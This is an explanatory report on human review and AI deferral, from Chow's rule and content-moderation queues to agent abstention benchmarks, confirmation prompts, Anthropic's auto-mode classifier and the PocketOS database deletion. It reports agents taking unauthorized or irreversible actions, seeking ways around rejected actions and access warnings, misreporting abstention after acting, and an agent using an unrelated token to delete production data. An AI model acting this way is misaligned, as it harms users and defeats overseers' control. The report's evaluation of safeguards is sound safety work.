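This is known as Chow's rule. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces the study of abstention with a fixed penalty to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers.

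If *d* is 0.1, the software should decide only when it is more than 90% confident. It would remove a post that has a 97% chance of breaking the rules, leave up one that has a 4% chance, and send one that has a 60% chance to a reviewer. This rule applies when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If one is worse, the range of cases worth sending to a reviewer shifts, as it did for the marketplace's two-day hold.

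A growing queue raises *d*. If staff time contributes 0.04 and each hour of waiting adds 0.01, *d* is 0.10 for a six-hour wait. For a 24-hour wait it is 0.28, and the software should decide any case in which it is more than 72% confident. Once the wait reaches 46 hours, *d* is 0.50 and the software should stop passing cases on, because the more likely of two options is right at least half the time.

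The cut-off also determines how many mistakes the software makes. Suppose the software is 99% confident about 600 of 1,000 posts, 95% confident about 200, 80% confident about 100 and 60% confident about the last 100. If those figures are accurate, the results are as follows.

| Lowest confidence at which the software decides | Posts it decides | Its mistakes | Its error rate | Total cost if *d* = 0.10 | Total cost if *d* = 0.28 |
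|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1% | 46 | 118 |
| 95% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 36 | 72 |
| 80% | 900 | 36 | 4% | 46 | 64 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% | 76 | 76 |

The total loss is the number of mistakes plus *d* for each post passed on to a person. Consistent with Chow's rule, the software should decide 800 posts when the wait is six hours and 900 when it is a day.

A company can make its software's error rate look very low by having the software leave every difficult case to a person. The rate therefore means little unless the company also publishes the share of cases that the software decides.

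### Choosing what reviewers see

Large platforms can send only a tiny share of posts to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of about 15,000 Facebook reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software makes three decisions. When a post arrives, it decides whether to keep or remove it, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. It also decides whether to add the post to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, it chooses which waiting post to show them. The software can identify only a post's type, for example from its words, while a reviewer can tell how harmful the individual post is.

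Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds for a post's estimated harm. The software removes posts above the upper one, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. Reviewers can get the wrong posts, because the estimate is an average for posts of the same type and doesn't show how much they differ. If half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm an hour and the other half do 1 unit of good, the average is zero, so they all go to review. If 80% of the posts of another type do 10 units of harm an hour and 20% do 10 units of good, the average harm is 6, so the software removes them all without review.

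Without a review, the best policy for posts of the first type loses 0.5 units an hour per post on average, and keeping them all is as good as removing them all. Removing every post of the second type loses an average of 2 units an hour per post, because a fifth of them are valuable. Reviewing a post of the second type therefore prevents four times as much loss, even though the software's decision is much less uncertain.

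Fixed thresholds also can't respond to a queue. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which one post arrives in every period and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each period. The software can't tell the posts apart, so a fixed threshold sends either all of them to the reviewer or none. If sending none leads to a loss of 100, sending all of them eventually leads to a loss of at least 67, because the queue keeps growing and few people are still looking at a post by the time the reviewer reaches it. An ideal system that sent half the posts and had them reviewed immediately would lose 50.

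Their alternative, called BACID, sends a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it unreviewed is large enough compared with the number of similar posts already waiting. In symbols, it sends a post of type *k* when

*βr*ₖ*ℓ*ₖ ≥ *Q*ₖ

Here *r*ₖ is the expected loss per period without a review, *ℓ*ₖ is the number of periods for which people view the post, and *Q*ₖ is the number of posts of that type in the queue. The constant *β* sets how readily the system uses its reviewers. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(*Kℓ*), where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ* is the longest viewing period.

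For the two types in the earlier example, with 100 hours of viewing each, *β* is about 0.07. BACID would send a post of the first type to reviewers only if three or fewer of that type were waiting, and a post of the second type only if 14 or fewer were. Reviewers therefore see posts that a fixed threshold would have withheld from them when the queue is short, but the software relies on its own guess when the queue is long.

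Lykouris and Weng's main result is a limit on BACID's average extra loss compared with an ideal system that has the same reviewers. For a given number of post types, this loss grows at most in proportion to the square root of the longest viewing period. With fixed thresholds, it can grow in proportion to the period itself. If people viewed posts for 100 times as long, BACID's limit would rise about tenfold and the worst case for fixed thresholds a hundredfold. They also prove that no fixed set of deterministic rules can always do better than square-root growth.

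### Learning only from reviewed posts

BACID estimates how harmful each type of post tends to be, using only posts that people have reviewed. If it never sends a certain type to reviewers, its estimate for that type can stay wrong indefinitely.

Lykouris and Weng show how this can happen even when the software deliberately uses a high estimate for unfamiliar posts. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The videos start arriving when many text posts are already waiting, and reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue, so they almost certainly never see a video. With no data on videos, the software estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them all up.

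The remedy is to reserve some reviews for learning. When the software has too little information about a type of post to classify it reliably, it puts one post of that type at the front of the queue. It never has more than one of these posts waiting, which limits how much of the reviewers' time goes to learning.

### Which post should a reviewer see first?

Lykouris and Weng assume that a post does the same harm in every period until people stop viewing it, but real audiences are much less predictable. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies how to order the queue when nobody knows which posts will become popular.

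In their main example, with view counts added for illustration, a harmful text post and a harmful video arrive every hour, and there is time to review only one post an hour. Each text post gets 200 views an hour for five hours. Each video gets 300 views in its first hour, then has an equal chance of getting either no more views or 600 an hour for the next four hours.

The two usual rules would both review the new video first. One ranks posts by current views, and the video has 300 while the text post has 200. The other ranks them by expected future views, and the video's average of 1,500 is more than the text post's 1,000. Every text post then goes unreviewed, which results in 1,000 harmful views an hour.

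It is better to wait an hour and see whether the video takes off. The reviewer removes it if it does, and otherwise can ignore it and remove a new text post. Each video gets 300 views during the wait, and half the text posts go unreviewed, which adds an average of 500 views an hour. The total is 800 views, a fifth fewer than under the usual rules.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into a score that a platform could compute for each waiting post:

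chance of a violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, up to a cap)

The cap keeps a post with a small chance of enormous popularity from going straight to the front of the queue, because a reviewer can still deal with it if it starts to spread. In simulations based on real YouTube viewing records, the score cut harmful views by at least 3.6% compared with existing methods. A platform could also prevent the same number with 11–20% fewer reviewer hours. The results are promising, but the researchers, two of whom work at Meta, made up the violation probabilities, and the simulations don't show what would happen on a live platform.

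### What happens in the meantime

When a system abstains, a default outcome applies until a person reviews the case. In the meantime, a post is up or down, a bank is holding the payment or has sent it, and an agent's task is unfinished. The system's designer has to choose this default, and it may matter more than the final decision if the case waits a long time.

Suppose a post is waiting for a person to review it and has a 30% chance of being harmful. Each hour online does 10 units of harm if the post is harmful, and each hour hidden does 2 units if it isn't. The expected harm per hour is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units if the platform leaves the post up and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units if it hides the post. The platform should therefore hide the post until the review, even though it is probably harmless.

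The default also needs an end date and a rule for what happens then, as there are for delayed UK payments and for disputes at Appeals Centre Europe. Without such a rule, a temporary measure can become permanent because nobody looked at the case.

A platform that bears little of the harm from a wrongful suspension can understaff its review queue and still describe its decisions as subject to human review.

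### Does the reviewer make a difference?

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right. In practice, a reviewer who sees the software's recommendation may accept it without checking properly, a tendency called automation bias. Agreeing may also be quicker for a busy reviewer, because nobody asks them to explain why they agreed.

Suppose the software is 60% confident in each of 100 cases, so its recommendation is wrong in 40. A reviewer who judges each case independently and errs 10% of the time would leave 10 mistakes. If she accepts half the recommendations without checking them, she leaves 25, and the company gets only half the benefit of the 100 reviews it pays for.

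Chow's rule can take this into account. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *e* the reviewer's error rate when she examines a case, and *a* the share of recommendations she accepts unexamined. Passing a case on is worthwhile only if the software's confidence is below

1 − *e* − *r* / (1 − *a*)

With *r* = 0.04 and *e* = 0.10, this limit is 86% for a reviewer who examines every case, 82% for one who examines half, and 50% for one who examines a tenth. Sending a case to the last reviewer is therefore never worthwhile.

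The Digital Services Act bans fully automated decisions on appeals, but this protects users only if a person examines the case and can overrule the software. The ban covers only appeals, so a user who doesn't appeal may never have a person look at the case.

A company can estimate how often its reviewers accept the software's recommendations without examining them. In the example above, reviewers who judge each case independently should disagree with the software in 42% of cases, correcting its mistake in 36% and introducing one in 6%. If they disagree in only 5%, they are probably accepting almost nine in ten recommendations unexamined. This estimate requires accurate confidence figures, because a low rate of disagreement could also mean that the software is more accurate than those figures suggest.

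A more direct test is to add cases with known answers and deliberately wrong recommendations, then count how many of the errors reviewers catch. The company could also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view. If reviewers copy the software's mistakes, its new training data will also record those mistakes as correct.

### Do language models know when not to answer?

A platform can set a cut-off on a classifier's score, but an AI agent often has to detect for itself that it lacks the information or authority to continue. Researchers first tested a simpler version of this ability with questions that have no definite answer.

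*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks what dose to give a dog prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good answer would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them worse, and the two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to abstain.

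Those models are now old, and some current ones much more reliably decline factual questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, measures how many of the questions a model fails to answer correctly get a wrong answer instead of a refusal. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model could score 0% by refusing every question, so the test also reports a net score that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. Carbon has the highest net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

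### Do agents know when not to act?

Declining to act is harder than declining to answer, because an agent may discover the problem halfway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs only by one change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

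Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at noticing conflicting evidence.

The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly abstained in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. An agent that followed the expected-cost rule would be more cautious before a bank transfer than before writing a summary.

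In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, the models claimed to have done so after they had already acted or delivered what they should have withheld. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping then leaves the traveller without a flight, so an agent should look for such problems before its first irreversible step. When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after it had already appeared in a tool's output.

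AI generated the tasks, and each model attempted each one only once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94–98% well designed, so faulty tasks probably explain only a small part of the failures. But the scores may be out of date, since the test didn't include this autumn's models.

### Do agents ask for help?

Often the best way for a system to abstain is to ask a person a question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only if the question was specifically about it. The agent usually had to start work before it could discover what was missing. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

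| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

The models could do most of the work, but they didn't find out what they needed to know. On programming tasks, none of them asked about more than 37% of the missing facts. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, the later Claude Opus 4.7 scores 28% overall, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6, but the difference is within the margin of error.

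An agent that asked its user 50 questions to uncover four of five missing facts would waste most of that person's time, so Trinh and colleagues also score how many of the questions are relevant. They trained a smaller model on a combined measure of relevance and coverage, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, even in the domain it hadn't trained on. This suggests better training could correct much of the problem.

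Models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran each model through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. By then, an agent may already have done something the answer would have ruled out. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any.

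A newer test, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents are especially poor at asking what they are forbidden to do. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks, with the goal, the background information or the restrictions (such as which files the agent could open) removed or made vague. It ran each model in four different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work.

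| What the instructions left out | Agent finished the task | Agent obeyed the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually stopped the work, which showed the user that something was wrong. Missing restrictions gave no such warning, because the agents finished as often as before, but they broke the unstated rules in every run they completed. When the rules were stated ambiguously, the agents obeyed them in only 46.6% of runs, which is harder to excuse than breaking a rule nobody gave them.

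The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers from the same agents' results with complete instructions. Answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing, because the agents rarely asked about them. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. A company may therefore get more useful questions by changing the harness, but before an agent starts work, users should still state what it may not touch.

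## Does asking the user to confirm prevent irreversible mistakes?

Users can't foresee everything an agent might touch, so many agents also ask for approval just before a risky step, giving the user a last chance to stop it. How many mistakes this prevents depends on how often the agent asks when it should and how often the user then notices the mistake. If an agent asks before 98% of mistaken payments but its user spots only 14% of those, confirmation prevents fewer than one in seven.

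### What a useful prompt contains

If Omar's agent had asked before it cancelled the wrong event, the prompt might have read "Allow delete_event, ID 48213, notify=true?" Omar had just told the agent to cancel something, so he would probably have agreed. A better prompt would be "Cancel Thursday's workshop and email its 40 participants? You can restore the calendar entry, but you can't recall the emails." This describes the effect, including the part he can't undo, and names the event in Omar's own terms, so he would see "workshop" where he expected "physiotherapy".

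The prompt also has to come while Omar can still put everything back. If the agent gave up the room and then asked only before sending the emails, he could refuse and still lose the room. But if it asked before looking at the calendar, it couldn't tell him which event it meant. The best time to ask is after the agent has worked out exactly what it will do and before it changes anything.

Computer commands are harder to describe, because their wording may not reveal what they do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "clean" command, meant to remove files the computer can regenerate. Each project defines what the command does, so in one project it removes only those files, while in another it also deletes the source code. A user who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

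Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs a command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a snapshot, runs the command in a sealed-off environment without network access, and lists what changed. A second AI model reads the list and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed a file, and on 102 matching tasks in which the same request and command did no harm.

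| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. An approver that saw only the conversation and the command prevented much of this harm, but it also blocked most of the harmless commands. Predicting the commands' effects didn't fix that problem, but observing them almost eliminated the wrongful blocks. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks and could be due to chance.

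The approver was an AI model, so the results don't show how well a person would use such a list. A trial run also works only for effects the software can undo. An agent can't send an email as a trial, though it can show the user the text and all the recipients.

Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which lets the agent act first, then shows it a summary of its changes after each command and relies on it to reverse any that were wrong. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. The agent completed the work safely in 22.5% of the tasks, compared with 60.8% under Caper.

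### Approving a plan, an action or nothing in particular

A user can approve a whole plan instead of individual actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can rewrite the plan, send it back, or accept it and choose whether to check each edit.

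Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood request. If the first line of a plan were "cancel the workshop", a user who didn't want that would object before anything happened. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. For example, a shop owner might approve a plan to "remove inactive customers" without knowing what the agent then finds, which is that there are 4,000 of them and 60 still owe her money.

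A prompt for a single action can include that detail, but the user sees it out of context. By the fourteenth prompt, she may no longer remember why the agent needs a particular folder or password.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a third kind of supervision, watch mode, which applied when the agent used its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as the user's email or bank account. The agent paused if the user left the conversation or became inactive. Watch mode relies on the user to spot a mistake and intervene in time, without asking them to approve anything. This is difficult when the agent needs only a moment to click "send", and the software can't detect whether a user who is present is paying attention.

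### Do agents ask when they should?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before finalizing actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In July 2025, it asked in 91% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The agent almost always asked before the most serious actions.

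OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports similar scores for later models, converted to percentages here.

| Type of action | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes messages | 99.9% | 98% | 99% |
| Confirmations in general | 91% | 94% | 93% |

The tests may have changed between the two reports, so differences of a point or two mean little. Scores did not clearly improve in a year, though those for payments and important messages had little room to improve. The 2025 score counts only missed confirmations as errors, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

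The newer models follow a written confirmation policy that the company or a developer can change. For example, a business could tell its agent to ask before any payment above 200 euros without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the agent did something the user hadn't authorized. The tests used simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often the agent took unauthorized actions with and without the confirmation policy.

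| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

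The policy helped Sol a great deal, especially with payments. It made less difference to Astra, which did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Neither model's data leaks fell as sharply as Sol's unauthorized payments, perhaps because an agent can leak data without recognizing that the action needs approval. OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

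A confirmation policy also covers only the actions its writers anticipated. An agent that asks before every payment can still overwrite a user's changes to a file without asking. In a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting such changes, Sol scored 0.83, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88.

Finally, for confirmation to work, the agent has to accept a refusal. OpenAI tested what its models do after an automated reviewer rejects an action. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol still tried to get the rejected action done in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. When the work environment gave a warning instead, such as a notice that access was denied, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, but any form of confirmation is weaker if the agent tries to get around a refusal.

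### Do people read what they approve?

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts about single actions. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the proposed actions were fine, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In August, Anthropic published a better test, which planted a dangerous command to see who would notice. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding work in an artificial codebase. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

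Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had required approval from both the classifier and the testers, the number of commands caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers noticed about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so adding their approval would have helped little.

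Their refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

The study has limits. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it work longer without supervision. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own customer database is in danger. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped a harmless one.

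Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

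People read some confirmation requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger, but they probably had to read the plans to decide that.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, users would have faced about 1.6 questions per task, or about 50 in 31 tasks.

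Users can therefore catch more mistakes when they are asked less often. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of which are dangerous, and its user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the user will catch 0.22 dangerous actions on average. If it asks only about the ten actions that look riskiest, and each dangerous action has an 80% chance of being among them, the user will catch an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.27, with 90 fewer interruptions. Most dangerous actions still go through in both cases.

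### Replacing most prompts with an automated check

Anthropic's response was auto mode, now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. It sorts actions into three tiers, which Anthropic described in March:

- **Tier 1:** Reading and searching go ahead without review, as do actions covered by narrow permissions the user has already given.
- **Tier 2:** Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
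- **Tier 3:** A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. An AI model first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the model reasons through the same material before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

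| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The overeager ones were 52 real cases in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the 17% is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The second stage removes most of the wrongful blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through.

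In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the code's shared history, which the user hadn't asked for.

As with the marketplace's detector, most blocks will still be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, roughly five in six blocks would stop a safe action.

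Wrongful blocks are tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry. The classifier sends its refusal back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer method and keeps working. For instance, if it can't permanently delete an old folder, it might move the folder to an archive. A wrongful block does more harm when there is no other method.

The software returns control to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without an interface for asking anyone, the software ends the run instead. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. An agent that reaches 20 in an hour is therefore probably attempting something it shouldn't or working in an environment the classifier misjudges.

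When control returns to the user, someone who approves nearly everything may approve an action the classifier has just blocked. Anthropic has ruled this out for the most serious leaks. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Why an independent test found far more misses

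In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorized actions, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. Each request came with a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change, and the environment contained similar items it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask it to cancel the job for ticket 4812 when the job for ticket 4819 had almost the same name.

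The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, more than half of them unauthorized.

| | Unauthorized actions | Of these, allowed | Authorized actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits exempt from review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The exemption for file edits explains only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results, since the miss rate would still be 70% without the exempt edits. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them later, but Ji and colleagues point out that this is less reassuring when the project folder also contains files that record the state of running systems.

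The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two rates. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, and counted an action as unauthorized if it affected anything outside the list. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and included only those that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, which may leave out subtle mistakes that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues say the two rates are not directly comparable.

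The labels are also imperfect. An AI model decided which actions were unauthorized, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Since the test in April, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved versions of code.

Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide for a developer working alone on a project with clearly named files. The independent result is more relevant to someone whose agent can cancel jobs on a computer shared by 200 colleagues. In that test, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

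Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the classifier's main problem is the information it gets, rather than how strict it is. They replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and left everything else in Claude Code unchanged. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on a general set of 682 tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks where the command's wording didn't reveal its effect. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so the exact rates may not apply to Anthropic's models.

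### Which actions still deserve a prompt?

A prompt is worth showing if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the interruption. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is a mistake, *k* the chance that the user notices, *H* the harm if nobody does, and *s* the cost of the interruption. The prompt is worthwhile when *pkH* > *s*, or

*H* > *s* / (*pk*)

If *s* is 1 and 1% of proposed actions are mistakes, an automated check that catches 89% of those mistakes would reduce *p* to about 0.11%.

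| Situation | *p* | *k* | Harm needed to justify a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated check, average tester | 1% | 13.6% | 735 |
| No automated check, after 50 prompts | 1% | 5% | 2,000 |
| After the check, ordinary prompt | 0.11% | 5% | About 18,000 |
| After the check, prompt clear enough that the user notices half the mistakes | 0.11% | 50% | About 1,800 |

The third row uses 5% because the testers caught about that share of the commands the classifier missed. The last row assumes that a clearer prompt would raise the share to 50%, which would justify asking about actions a tenth as harmful.

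*H* should include only harm that the user can't undo cheaply. An agent therefore shouldn't ask before it saves a new version of a document or edits a file that version control protects. It should ask before these actions, even if an automated check has approved them:

- paying a new recipient, or paying more than a limit the user has set
- sending a sensitive message, or any message to a large group
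- deleting data that has no working backup
- changing who can see or control something important
- changing a live system that customers depend on, which Anthropic still recommends users review themselves

A prompt is also worthwhile when only the user can settle the doubt. No classifier can tell from the calendar alone which of Thursday's events Omar meant, but he can answer in a second. The agent could combine related steps into one prompt, so he sees one list of forty recipients instead of forty requests. It could also ask him to choose between two events rather than answer yes or no. He could approve "Cancel Thursday's session?" out of habit, but he would have to read "physiotherapy, 10 am" and "workshop, 2 pm, 40 participants" to choose between them.

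## How do narrow permissions and undo limit the damage an agent can do?

A confirmation prompt works only if the agent asks and the user notices the mistake. Narrow permissions and undo can limit the damage even when neither happens. Narrow permissions block some of the agent's actions, and undo lets people reverse mistakes that aren't blocked. In April, PocketOS, a small software company, lost its main database because both were missing where it needed them.

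### One call, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

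A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When some login details didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or storage disk, on Railway. For that it needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task.

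Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send one command deleting the volume that held the live production database customers depended on. Railway's system deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

The agent had instructions against this kind of behaviour, including one never to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked why it had acted, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced the action.

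A control at any of several points could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

| What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent searched unrelated files and found a token | A sandbox, a sealed-off environment that contained only the files for the task |
| A token meant for domains could also delete storage | A token that could change only domain settings |
| An agent working on staging reached production | Separate credentials for the two environments |
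| Railway ran the command without asking anyone | Approval through a channel the agent couldn't use, such as Crane's phone |
| The deletion took effect immediately | A delay before permanent deletion |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | A backup elsewhere that the token couldn't reach |

Using several of these controls is much safer than relying on one, provided they fail independently. If three controls each fail one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in 1,000. But if the same token can delete the volume, cancel the delay and erase the backup, one mistake defeats all of them.

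Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident. The programming interface that the agent used had no such delay.

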